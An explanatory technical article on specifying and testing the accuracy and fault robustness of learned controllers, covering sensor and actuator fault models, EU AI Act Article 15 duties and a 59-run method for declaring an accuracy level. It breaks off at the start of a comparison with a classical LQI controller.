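# Accuracy and robustness of learned controllers under faults: how they are specified and tested

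## Learned controllers, their faults and how performance is stated

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a heading or a voltage, close to a wanted value. In most industrial equipment an engineer writes the rule that the controller follows, but a learned controller gets its rule from training. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers until the network turns measurements into useful commands. Researchers have tried learned controllers on aircraft, underwater vehicles, chemical reactors, building cooling and power electronics, mostly in simulation, and at least one has worked in orbit. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that pointed the small satellite InnoCube by commanding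 its reaction wheels, spinning masses whose changes of speed turn the craft. In seven repeated trials the network met the accuracy criterion of 1° per axis every time, while the satellite's conventional controller met it three times.

A result like that holds for the conditions of the trial. Sensors wear, valves jam, records arrive late, and a network may respond to the altered readings in ways nobody designed or checked. Engineers call an abnormal condition in a component or data stream a fault. A failure is the loss of the ability to do the required job, and a fault does not always lead to one. Whoever specifies a learned controller has to state how accurate it is when everything works and how much of that accuracy must remain under particular faults. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act makes the first of these statements a legal duty.

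### The control loop

For example, a steam valve heats a tank of water that should stay at 60 °C. The tank is the plant, the physical system under control, and 60 °C is the setpoint, $r$. A thermometer measures the true temperature $y$ and gives a reading $y_m$. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint and computes a command $u_c$, such as "valve 40% open". The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant, and $u_{ac}$ is the action it actually applies. The water warms or cools, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

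The notation that separates $y$ from $y_m$ and $u_c$ from $u_{ac}$ comes from *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025). In a loop without faults, the two signals in each pair are nearly equal. A sensor fault makes $y_m$ differ from $y$, and an actuator fault makes $u_{ac}$ differ from $u_c$.

The controller itself is a function from readings and setpoint to commands. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the name "policy" for it, as most of the machine-learning literature does. At time step $k$,

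$$u_{c,k} = \pi(y_{m,k}, r_k).$$

Learning a controller means finding $\pi$ from data.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

In reinforcement learning the program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after every step. Training changes $\pi$ so as to raise the expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer's wishes enter only through the reward. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, used the negative of a cost that conventional control engineers have long minimised: a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. For the tank a simple version would be $R_t = -(q e_t^2 + \rho u_t^2)$,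 with $e_t$ the temperature error and $u_t$ the steam. The weights matter. If $\rho$ is large, the best policy under this reward leaves the water slightly too cool, because the last half degree costs more in steam than it earns in accuracy.

Imitation trains a network to copy an expert, either a person or an existing controller. A common choice is model predictive control, which at every step uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of future commands and applies only the first. This can be too slow for fast equipment. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a trained network may replace the controller where computing time is the only obstacle. The designer runs the slow controller offline for many plant states $x_i$, stores its commands $u_i$, and trains the network $\pi$ to reproduce them, typically by minimizing $\sum_i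 \lVert \pi(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2$.

A predictive controller can build limits on temperature or valve opening into its calculation, but these explicit guarantees generally do not carry over to a neural network trained to imitate it. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) centres on this difficulty. Designers can recover some of the guarantees by adding safety margins or correcting the network's output. For reinforcement learning without a model of the plant, the overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

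How well a network copies a controller also depends on its training examples. Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, trained small networks to control a power converter. Examples spread evenly over all possible states gave even performance, but very small networks could then do poorly in the states where the converter normally runs. Giving more weight to chosen regions improved the result. This weighting can also be a drawback under faults, because a faulty reading can push the network's input into a region that was given little weight in training.

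### Measures of accuracy

The tracking error is the difference between the setpoint and the true value, $e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$. Engineers often examine it with a step test, in which the setpoint changes suddenly. The examples below assume a step from 20 to 60 °C.

| Measure | Definition | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square (RMS) tracking error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^2(t)\,dt}$ over a test of length $T$ | Always 0.5 °C too cool: 0.5 °C |
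| Steady-state error | $r - y$ once the response has levelled off | Levels off at 59.5 °C: 0.5 °C |
| Overshoot | Highest value above the setpoint, as a percentage of the step | Peak at 64 °C: 10% |
| Settling time | Time until $y$ enters a band around its final value and stays there | Inside the band for good after 12 minutes |
| Share of time outside limits | Fraction of $T$ during which $\lvert e \rvert$ exceeds a limit $L$ | Error above 1 °C for 1 minute in 60: 1.7% |

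No single measure is enough. A tank that is 0.5 °C too cool for an hour has the same RMS error, 0.5 °C, as one that is at the right temperature for 59 minutes and about 3.9 °C too hot for one minute. If the contents spoil at 63 °C, only the peak or the share of time outside limits can show whether the batch was ruined.

Works also define the same terms differently. Sarhadi measures rise time, the time a response takes to climb, from 0 to 100% of the final value, while Agyei and colleagues measure it from 10 to 90%. Settling bands of 2% and 5% are both common. Because the band lies around the final value, a tank that levels off at 58 °C counts as settled even if the target was different, so a settling time means little without the steady-state error.

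A usable specification sets limits on the measures. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), a study in which language models tune conventional controllers, requires the response to enter a ±5% band and stay there, with overshoot below 15% and steady-state error below 1%. The study calculates steady-state error from the mean of the last part of the response, so that one stray final sample cannot decide whether the controller passes. Percentage limits need a stated base. For the tank, 1% is 0.6 °C if the base is the setpoint and 0.4 °C if it is the step, so it is safer to state the limit in degrees.

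### Nominal accuracy, consistency, robustness and fault tolerance

Nominal accuracy is accuracy when all components and data are working as intended. Consistency is how little that accuracy varies between runs, between installed units and over the system's life. The seven satellite trials are evidence of consistency between runs on one craft, but they do not show how accurate the controller would be on a second craft, or on the same one after five years.

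Networks trained from different random starts end up different. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, repeated their training from three random starts and compared how much sensor faults multiplied each network's error. In 18 of 20 combinations of network type and dataset, that factor varied by no more than 0.118 between starts. An accuracy figure from one training run therefore describes only that run's network, and anyone who retrains has to measure again.

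Robustness means keeping performance within a stated limit under stated disturbances or faults. High nominal accuracy does not guarantee it, and a robustness figure on its own can mislead. Windmann and colleagues fed faulty sensor histories to forecasting programs and compared the mean squared error with the error on clean data. On records from an electricity transformer, the most robust program was a recurrent network, which processes readings in order and carries a memory forward. Its worst fault multiplied its error by only 1.06, against 1.25 for a simple linear forecaster. But the linear forecaster was more accurate in both conditions, with an error of 0.44 against 0.66 on clean data and 0.55 against 0.71 under each program's worst fault. The recurrent network had less accuracy to lose, so a requirement should state an absolute error under fault as well as a ratio.

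Averaging error over many faults can hide a model's failure under particular ones. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six types of model that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. Besides average error, they recorded the mildest fault at which a model did no better than always guessing the average of its training data. Every model did worse than that guess in at least one fault setting. Neither benchmark includes feedback, since a forecast does not change the next sensor reading as a controller's command does. The results are therefore a reason to test a controller, but they cannot replace a closed-loop test, in which the commands act on the plant.

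Fault tolerance is a whole system's ability to keep doing its job after a fault, if necessary by other means, such as a spare sensor, a changed control rule or a backup controller. Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), who worked on a wheeled robot of about 6.5 tonnes, distinguish passive from active designs in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*. A passive design relies on one controller that can cope only with the faults its designers foresaw, but it loses no time on diagnosis. An active design detects and identifies the fault and then adjusts the controller, which helps only if the plant stays stable in the meantime. Many systems combine the two, using the passive part to hold the plant steady during diagnosis.

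### Fault models

A fault model is a formula that replaces the healthy relation between two signals. For a sensor the healthy relation is $y_m = y$.

| Sensor fault | Formula | Thermometer in water at 60 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y_m = y + b$ | $b = 2$: reads 62 |
| Gain error | $y_m = g\,y$ | $g = 0.95$: reads 57 |
| Noise | $y_m = y + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | $\sigma = 1$: about a third of readings are off by more than 1 °C |
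| Stuck value | $y_m = c$ | Reads $c$ at any temperature |
| Dropout | No $y_m$ from $t_0$ to $t_0 + \Delta$ | Software often repeats the last reading |
| Delay | $y_m(t) = y(t - d)$ | $d = 30$ s: shows the temperature of half a minute ago |

Real faults vary widely in size. Windmann and colleagues cite aerospace work with biases from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value and gain factors from 0.3 to 0.7. A delay leaves every value correct but can still be dangerous, because the controller keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. The loop becomes unstable if the delay exceeds a limit that control engineers call the delay margin.

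For an actuator the healthy relation is $u_{ac} = u_c$.

| Actuator fault | Formula | Steam valve |
|---|---|---|
| Lost effectiveness | $u_{ac} = (1 - \ell)\,u_c$ | $\ell = 0.25$: a partly clogged valve passes three quarters of the steam |
| Offset | $u_{ac} = u_c + b$ | Leaks steam when shut |
| Jam | $u_{ac} = c$ | Stays 30% open |
| Rate limit | $\lvert du_{ac}/dt \rvert \le v$ | Needs a minute to open where it once needed ten seconds |

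Even a healthy actuator has a rate limit, so a rate-limit fault means that the limit is lower than the design assumed. Sarhadi links several aircraft crashes to neglect of limits on the size and speed of commands.

One equation can cover several of these cases. Lu and colleagues write the torque on a spacecraft as the command, reduced by a loss factor on each axis, plus an offset. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) uses the same form, $u_{ac} = s\,u_c + \delta$, for a robot with eight thrusters. A weakened thruster has $s$ between 0 and 1, a dead one has $s = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, and a valve stuck open adds a constant $\delta$. For a jammed aileron or rudder, *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the stuck angle as a fraction, from −1 to 1,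 of the surface's maximum angle, which is convenient for comparing aircraft of different sizes.

A statement of a fault's size has to name the quantity being measured. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025), the fault reduces one motor's speed to between 0.8 and 0.9 of normal. Thrust grows with the square of speed, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so a 20% loss of speed is a 36% loss of thrust. A reader who sees only "20% fault" can't tell whether the controller was handling a 20% loss of speed or of thrust. The study did not cover complete motor failure.

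Data can also go wrong while the sensor works:

- **Stale timestamps.** A record arrives late or carries the wrong time. If the readings 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 land on a clock that runs at half speed, they become 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, and a tank appears to warm half as fast as it does.
- **Missing values.** Software that fills the gap with the last reading turns this into a stuck value.
- **Swapped channels.** The controller receives the inlet temperature under the tank's label: $y_{m,1} = y_2$ and $y_{m,2} = y_1$.
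- **Wrong units.** A reading in Fahrenheit follows $y_m = 1.8y + 32$. Water at 60 °C appears as 140, and the controller shuts off the steam.
- **Drift.** A stored calibration slowly goes out of date, so that $y_m = y + kt$.

Formulas are useful for defining faults because a word like "drift" can mean different things. Drift is a constant offset in the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, but it grows with time in the one by Brandt and colleagues. Other authors use "data drift" for a slow change in operating conditions during which every reading is correct. Two laboratories could therefore both report robustness to drift without having tested any of the same conditions.

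### The tank with a biased thermometer

Suppose the tank's only thermometer reads 2 °C too high, so $y_m = y + 2$. The controller acts on the logged error, $r - y_m$, and a good controller brings this to zero. Many conventional controllers do so through integral action, which adds up the remaining error over time and keeps changing the command until nothing is left to add. The loop comes to rest when

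$$60 - (y + 2) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad y = 58\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The logged steady-state error is 0 °C, but the true error is 2 °C. A learned controller that tracks its readings equally well has the same true error, and tracking them more closely only makes it hold the wrong temperature more precisely.

Other thermometer faults affect the same loop differently. If the thermometer has a gain of 0.95, the water settles at $60/0.95$, about 63.2 °C. If it sticks at 58 °C, the logged error stays at 2 °C and integral action keeps opening the valve until it is fully open. If it sticks at exactly 60 °C, the logged error is zero while the real temperature varies with the weather and the steam pressure.

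A range check catches neither the bias nor the value stuck at 60, since both readings are plausible for a tank of warm water. The indirect evidence is weak. If heat loss is proportional to the difference from a 20 °C room, holding 58 °C takes 5% less steam than holding 60 °C, and a change in the weather could hide that. Testers must therefore measure accuracy against the true temperature, which a simulator provides at every step. On a real plant they need a second, calibrated thermometer, because the controller's log alone cannot rule out such a fault.

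### A template for a fault requirement

The requirement "The controller shall be robust to sensor faults" is too vague to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits robustness into two questions: "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", meaning the disturbances the system has to withstand. A requirement that covers both has seven entries, filled in here for the tank.

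| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault type | Constant bias on the tank thermometer, $y_m = y + b$ | To what |
| Size | $b$ anywhere from −2 to +2 °C | To what |
| Onset | Sudden, at any time, including during heating | To what |
| Duration | Up to 8 hours | To what |
| Permitted loss of accuracy | True steady-state error at most 0.8 °C, against 0.3 °C without the fault | Of what |
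| Recovery time | Back within 0.8 °C no later than 10 minutes after onset | Of what |
| Required fallback | Otherwise close the steam valve and raise an alarm | What happens when the limits do not hold |

A fault's type determines its formula, and its size determines the numbers in that formula. Onset matters because a sudden jump is easier to notice than a slow drift, and because the plant behaves differently during heating than at rest. It should also be clear whether training included the fault. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), the faults appear only after training and the controller isn't told when one occurs, which is a harder test than repeating faults from the training set.

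How long a fault lasts can determine whether a system should keep running. Heydari Shahna and colleagues assume that their robot can keep operating for a short while with a speed sensor that is stuck or sends no readings, but must stop for repair if the fault persists. They require an immediate stop if a valve is stuck or stops working, because commands no longer reach the wheel. *Tureis* (2026), a study of household sensors, includes the start time and duration of each fault in its formulas, which makes a test repeatable.

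The nominal accuracy has to come first because the permitted loss is measured against it. How much loss is tolerable depends on the use, and Tamponi and colleagues argue for tighter limits where the risk is higher. Without a limit on recovery time, a controller could pass on its final value even if the water had been scalding for an hour. Lu and colleagues also ask for recovery time in comparisons of spacecraft controllers. The fallback covers faults that are larger or last longer than the table allows.

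Filling in the entries can also show that changing the controller will not solve the problem. With one thermometer, a 2 °C bias leaves no error in the log to correct, and neither a learned nor a conventional controller can meet a limit of 0.8 °C unless another measurement reveals the bias. The tank therefore needs a second thermometer. If the two disagree, their readings do not show which is wrong, so the plant's owner must buy a third or accept that the fallback will sometimes shut off the steam.

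## The EU AI Act: declaring accuracy and staying consistent

The owner of the tank does not have to write down any of those seven entries, but the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires something similar for some systems. Its Article 15 applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk. It requires the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name) to achieve an appropriate accuracy, declare it, maintain it over the years and prepare for faults. The Act lets the provider choose the numbers. It also leaves out many controllers, and in July 2026 the EU changed which ones it covers.

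### What Article 15 requires

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It doesn't quantify either requirement. Tests before sale can show whether a controller performs consistently between runs and, if the provider tests several units, between units, but they can't show whether it will still do so in its tenth year. The Act relies on post-market monitoring, the collection of performance data after sale, to cover those later years. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

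Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. A metric is a measure, such as RMS tracking error, and a level is its value, such as 0.3 °C. Since the provider picks the metric, it can choose one that makes the controller look good. For example, a tank that is always slightly cool and one that briefly overheats can have the same RMS error.

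Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. For the tank, a second thermometer would be a technical measure and a yearly calibration an organisational one. The Article allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, but doesn't require them to use it. What counts as fail-safe depends on the plant. Closing the steam valve makes the tank safe, but closing the valve at a station that supplies gas to homes would leave them without heating in January.

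Article 15(4) doesn't specify the type, size or duration of the faults a system must withstand, although "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate". The provider therefore decides whether to test a biased sensor, a jammed valve or a late record. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks separately.

The rest of Article 15(4) concerns systems that continue to learn in service. Their provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs of later operations. The wording fits software that ranks people, but a controller can have the same problem because its commands affect the readings it later learns from. For example, a controller in a gas network might hold the pressure steady for months while updating itself on records from that period. It may then lose the responses it once learned for a sudden surge in demand, because the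 recent records contain no surges. A provider can avoid this loop by freezing the neural network at delivery, retraining it offline on records that include the rare cases, and testing each new version before release.

### The instructions for use and the technical file

Article 13 of the Act lists what the instructions for use must contain. These instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Annex IV covers the technical documentation, which the provider prepares for authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products). The table shows the entries from both that matter most for accuracy and faults, with invented examples for a learned controller that holds the pressure at the outlet of a gas station.

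| Required statement | Document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level of accuracy, with its metric | Instructions | Outlet pressure within 0.14 bar of the setpoint |
| Level of robustness | Instructions | Within 0.25 bar if the sensor has a bias of up to 0.1 bar |
| Circumstances that may affect these levels | Instructions | Inlet pressure below 20 bar |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance | Instructions | Ten years, with a sensor calibration every year |
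| Changes planned in advance | Both | Retraining once a year, followed by the same tests |
| Test procedures, test data and metrics | Technical file | Simulated days, and how the tester chose them |
| Dated and signed test reports | Technical file | One for each software version |
| Why the metric is appropriate | Technical file | Largest error, because a short peak can damage a pipe |

Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect. The "permitted loss of accuracy" in the tank's template can therefore go in the instructions, next to the nominal accuracy.

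The deployer gets the declared figure but not necessarily the test reports behind it, which belong to the technical file. A network operator who wants to know whether 0.14 bar is based on five runs or five thousand should therefore ask for the reports in the purchase contract. The Act also allows small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, to supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to design.

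### Which controllers are covered

A controller that only follows rules written by people is generally not an AI system under the Act. The duties can therefore arrive when a plant replaces its conventional controller with a learned one, but only if the new one is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for this to happen:

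- **Regulated products, Article 6(1).** The AI system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the laws listed in Annex I. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check before sale. The list includes laws on lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances.
- **Listed uses, Article 6(2).** The system has a use that appears in Annex III. For controllers the relevant entry is critical infrastructure. It covers safety components that help to run important digital networks, road traffic or the water, gas, heating and electricity supply.

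Both cases depend almost entirely on the definition of "safety component", which covers a component that fulfils a safety function and also one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that a component fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce such risks. A provider states the intended purpose in its own documents, but rewording them doesn't change the consequences of a malfunction, which depend on the design of the plant.

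The same Regulation inserted two paragraphs into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, user assistance or quality control. Paragraph 1b removes this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving controller is therefore excluded only if its errors would not endanger people. Damage to property is less clear, because the definition mentions property and paragraph 1b does not. A controller whose only possible harm is a burst pipe in an empty cellar might or might not be excluded.

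The 2026 Regulation also changed the dates and moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products in Section B.

| Controller | Source of the accuracy and robustness duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | AI Act, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift, gas appliance or pressure equipment | AI Act, through Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
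| Safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation, through new delegated acts | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in civil aviation | Aviation rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

Delegated acts are rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. The delegated acts for machinery must add health and safety requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, including those on accuracy and robustness. They must also give a consistent level of protection. A maker of learned controllers for industrial robots can therefore expect duties like those in Article 15, but does not yet know their wording. Other delegated acts, due by 2 August 2027, may limit the AI Act's requirements for products in Section A where the product law already protects people equally well.

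A high-risk controller placed on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, if one unit was sold before that date, the provider may go on selling identical units of the same type and model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The preamble does not discuss whether retraining a network on new data is a significant design change. One technical reason to treat it as one is that a retrained network can respond differently to the same fault.

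### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the Parliament and Council signed the amending Regulation. The law firm Arendt gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, and Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's page still presents the text as a draft. Even the final guidelines will not be law, but Secure Privacy expects market authorities to use them as a starting point.

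In the draft, the European Commission counts a critical infrastructure system as high-risk only if its operator is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as such under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system used by any other operator is outside this category. Operators need not reveal their status, so a provider may not know whether its customer is a critical entity. To address this, the Commission says a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its purchasing documents without saying why.

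The draft also gives examples, some of them close to control work:

| System | Classification in the draft | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | High-risk | Limits possible harm to road users |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk | Is a safety component |
| Predicts maintenance needs of gas pipelines | Not high-risk | Independent safety systems remain in operation |
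| Forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid | Not high-risk | Core safety functions are separate |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk | No direct link to potential harm |

The boundaries are not always easy to follow. The draft treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The Commission also leaves imbalance forecasters out of the high-risk category, though it accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability and disturb the supply.

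A larger difficulty is that the European Commission uses two different tests for a safety component. In the part on infrastructure, a system counts "only if" it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting danger or limiting harm. In the part on regulated products, a system also counts if it is dangerous when it fails, whatever its purpose. The new Article 6(1b) supports this wider test, and its wording is not limited to regulated products. The final guidelines will need to reconcile the two tests, and until then a provider who relies on the narrower one for infrastructure is taking a legal risk.

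### An energy optimiser and a gas pressure controller

A learned energy optimiser in an office building chooses temperature setpoints and switching times for the heating and cooling to lower the energy bill. Annex III does not apply, since its heating entry concerns operators of district heating and cooling, so the optimiser could be high-risk only under Annex I. The European Commission finds that two similar products, a smart thermostat and a program that schedules heating around a household's habits, are not safety components if a malfunction leads only to discomfort or higher bills. By the same reasoning, the office optimiser is not high-risk, and its provider has no duty under Article 15 to declare anything.

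The answer can change with the commands the optimiser can give. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that optimises combustion in household gas appliances. Its purpose is also efficiency, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. The same would apply to an office optimiser that sets the mixture of air and gas in a boiler. Where the law on gas appliances requires a third-party assessment of that boiler, the optimiser is high-risk, and the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The danger is less obvious with hot water. Legionella bacteria grow in lukewarm water, so an optimiser that is allowed to let a storage tank cool from 60 to 40 °C can endanger health while saving energy.

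The gas pressure controller reduces the pressure from a high-pressure main to 4 bar for a local network, where excess pressure can damage pipes and appliances. If the provider intends the controller to keep the pressure within safe limits, it performs a function on the Commission's list, which is to control or limit possible harm by directly protecting the infrastructure. If it performs that function and its user is a gas company that is a critical entity, it is high-risk under Annex III from 2 December 2027. If it is also a safety component of pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the pressure equipment law.

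Many gas stations have a separate mechanical valve that shuts when the pressure rises too far. The European Commission wants such a backup to count in the assessment if it could prevent the harm. A provider could then argue that the learned controller only regulates the flow and that the valve provides the safety. The argument is weaker if one fault could disable both, for instance through a shared sensor, power supply or software. Article 15(4) recommends backups as a way to make a system robust, but if the provider's argument succeeds, Article 15 would not apply to the controller and the provider would not have to declare its accuracy.

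### The European standards

The Act leaves the detailed specifications for high-risk systems to harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but a provider who follows one that is listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

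The harmonised standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one standard had appeared by then, covering quality management (how a provider organises its work). The rest were still in development.

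The draft European standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. In August 2026 the standards bodies registered separate projects, Part 4 for accuracy and Part 5 for robustness. Cybersecurity has its own draft, prEN 18282. None of them yet gives a provider the presumption of conformity, and the rules for critical infrastructure begin to apply in December 2027.

The delay matters most to makers of products in Section A of Annex I. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a manufacturer of a high-risk system may do this only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can adopt. If accuracy and robustness are still not covered in August 2028, the maker of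 a learned burner control will have to pay for an outside assessment, even where the gas appliance law would otherwise let it assess the product itself.

### A law without thresholds

Critics object that the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without naming a metric, a threshold or a test. Tamponi and colleagues complain that providers get little concrete guidance on demonstrating robustness. If two companies sold identical pressure controllers, one could declare an average error of 0.02 bar and the other a largest error of 0.14 bar, and a buyer could not compare their accuracy from the instructions. An authority would also find it hard to prove that a declared level was inappropriate.

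The usual defence of leaving numerical limits out of the Act is that a law for all sectors has no alternative. Article 15 applies to pressure controllers and to software that selects students or assesses creditworthiness, and no single unit or limit fits them all. Even among controllers, an error of 1 °C may be trivial in an office but disastrous in a chemical reactor. Numbers in a law would also be slow to change. Standards can be more specific, and Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology authorities. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for common principles and separate ones for each field, and they do not ask for numbers in the Act itself.

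The reply explains why the Act sets no threshold in bar or degrees, but it is less convincing as a reason for not specifying the form of the declaration. Providers of any system with measurable performance, in any sector, could reasonably state how many tests they ran, how they chose the conditions and how sure they are of the result. Annex IV requires much of this, but in the technical file rather than the instructions. A standard for all sectors may also cover only methods, in which case the plant's engineers or the buyer's contract will still set the limit.

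### A declared level from 59 runs

A provider can produce a defensible figure without waiting for the standards. For the pressure controller, it first states the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the figure is to hold: say, an inlet pressure of 20 to 40 bar, a flow of 500 to 5,000 cubic metres an hour and a gas temperature of −5 to 20 °C. A program draws 59 days at random from this envelope, each independent of the others, and the controller runs through every one in a simulator. The result of each run is the largest true error of the day,

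$$E = \max_t \lvert r(t) - y(t) \rvert.$$

If the worst of the 59 results is 0.14 bar, the provider can declare, with 95% confidence, that the error stays within 0.14 bar on at least 95% of days drawn from the same envelope.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $L$ be the error that the controller stays below on exactly 95% of days. The provider does not know $L$, but each test run has a probability of 0.95 of staying below it. The declared figure is too low only if all 59 runs do so, and the probability of that is

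$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

Otherwise, at least one run has an error of $L$ or more, so the error on at least 95% of days is no larger than the worst one observed. The confidence is $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.952$. With 58 runs it would be 0.949, just short of the target. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. This is useful for neural networks because their errors may be tiny on most days and large on a few.

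In general, to cover a share $p$ of runs with confidence $c$, the number of runs must satisfy $n \ge \ln(1-c)/\ln p$. For a confidence of 95%:

| Share of future runs covered | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Covering 95% of days still allows the error to exceed 0.14 bar on up to 18 days a year, and the calculation does not limit how large the error can be on those days. That may be acceptable for ordinary accuracy if an independent valve protects the pipes, but it is far too weak for the failure rates that safety standards require.

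The calculation also fails if the provider tests several networks and publishes the best result. Suppose ten equally good networks each go through 59 runs, and the provider sells the one with the smallest worst error. The chance that that error is too low is $1 - 0.952^{10}$, or about 39%, instead of 5%. The provider has to choose the network first and then test it on 59 new runs.

Faults need to be tested in separate runs. If a tenth of the sampled days include a sensor fault and the controller may exceed its limit on 5% of all days, those 5% could all be days with a fault, and the controller could then exceed its limit on half of the days with a fault. A provider who wants to declare a level for a biased sensor should draw 59 days that all contain such a bias, with its size and onset chosen at random from the stated ranges. This gives a second figure, which goes in the robustness entry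 in the instructions.

The calculation does not account for drift, because the 59 runs used the controller and plant as simulated at the time of the test. Valves wear, sensors lose their calibration and customers change their habits, so by the fifth year daily conditions no longer follow the distribution the provider sampled. To support a claim of consistency over the lifecycle, the provider would have to repeat the test at intervals, with the simulator adjusted to the plant's current condition. It would also need to compare the results with readings from a calibrated gauge at the station, since simulator errors carry over into the declared figure.

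The bound also depends on how the program samples days. If it picks all flows equally often, but the real network spends most of the winter near its maximum flow, the 95% applies to a mixture of days that never occurs. The bound does not cover conditions outside the envelope, such as a night at −12 °C, no matter how many runs are made above −5 °C. The instructions should list such cold among the circumstances that may affect accuracy, and the controller needs a rule for it, for example handing over to a backup controller when the gas gets colder than −5 °C.

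## A bench comparison of learned and classical controllers

The 59 runs give a declared figure for one controller, but a buyer also wants to know how a conventional controller would perform on the same plant. Agyei and colleagues compared four reinforcement-learning methods with one classical design on four plants, in a 2025 preprint and a longer journal version published in July 2026. The classical controller performed better on some plants and worse on others. The learned controllers had their clearest advantage where the classical controller lacked a standard protection.

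### Five controllers and one cost

The classical controller is a linear-quadratic regulator with integral action, or LQI. Its designer writes a linear model of the plant, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, in which the state $x$ contains quantities such as positions and speeds, plus the tracking error added up over time. A standard equation then gives the matrix $K$ for which the command $u = -Kx$ minimises

$$J = \int \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt,$$

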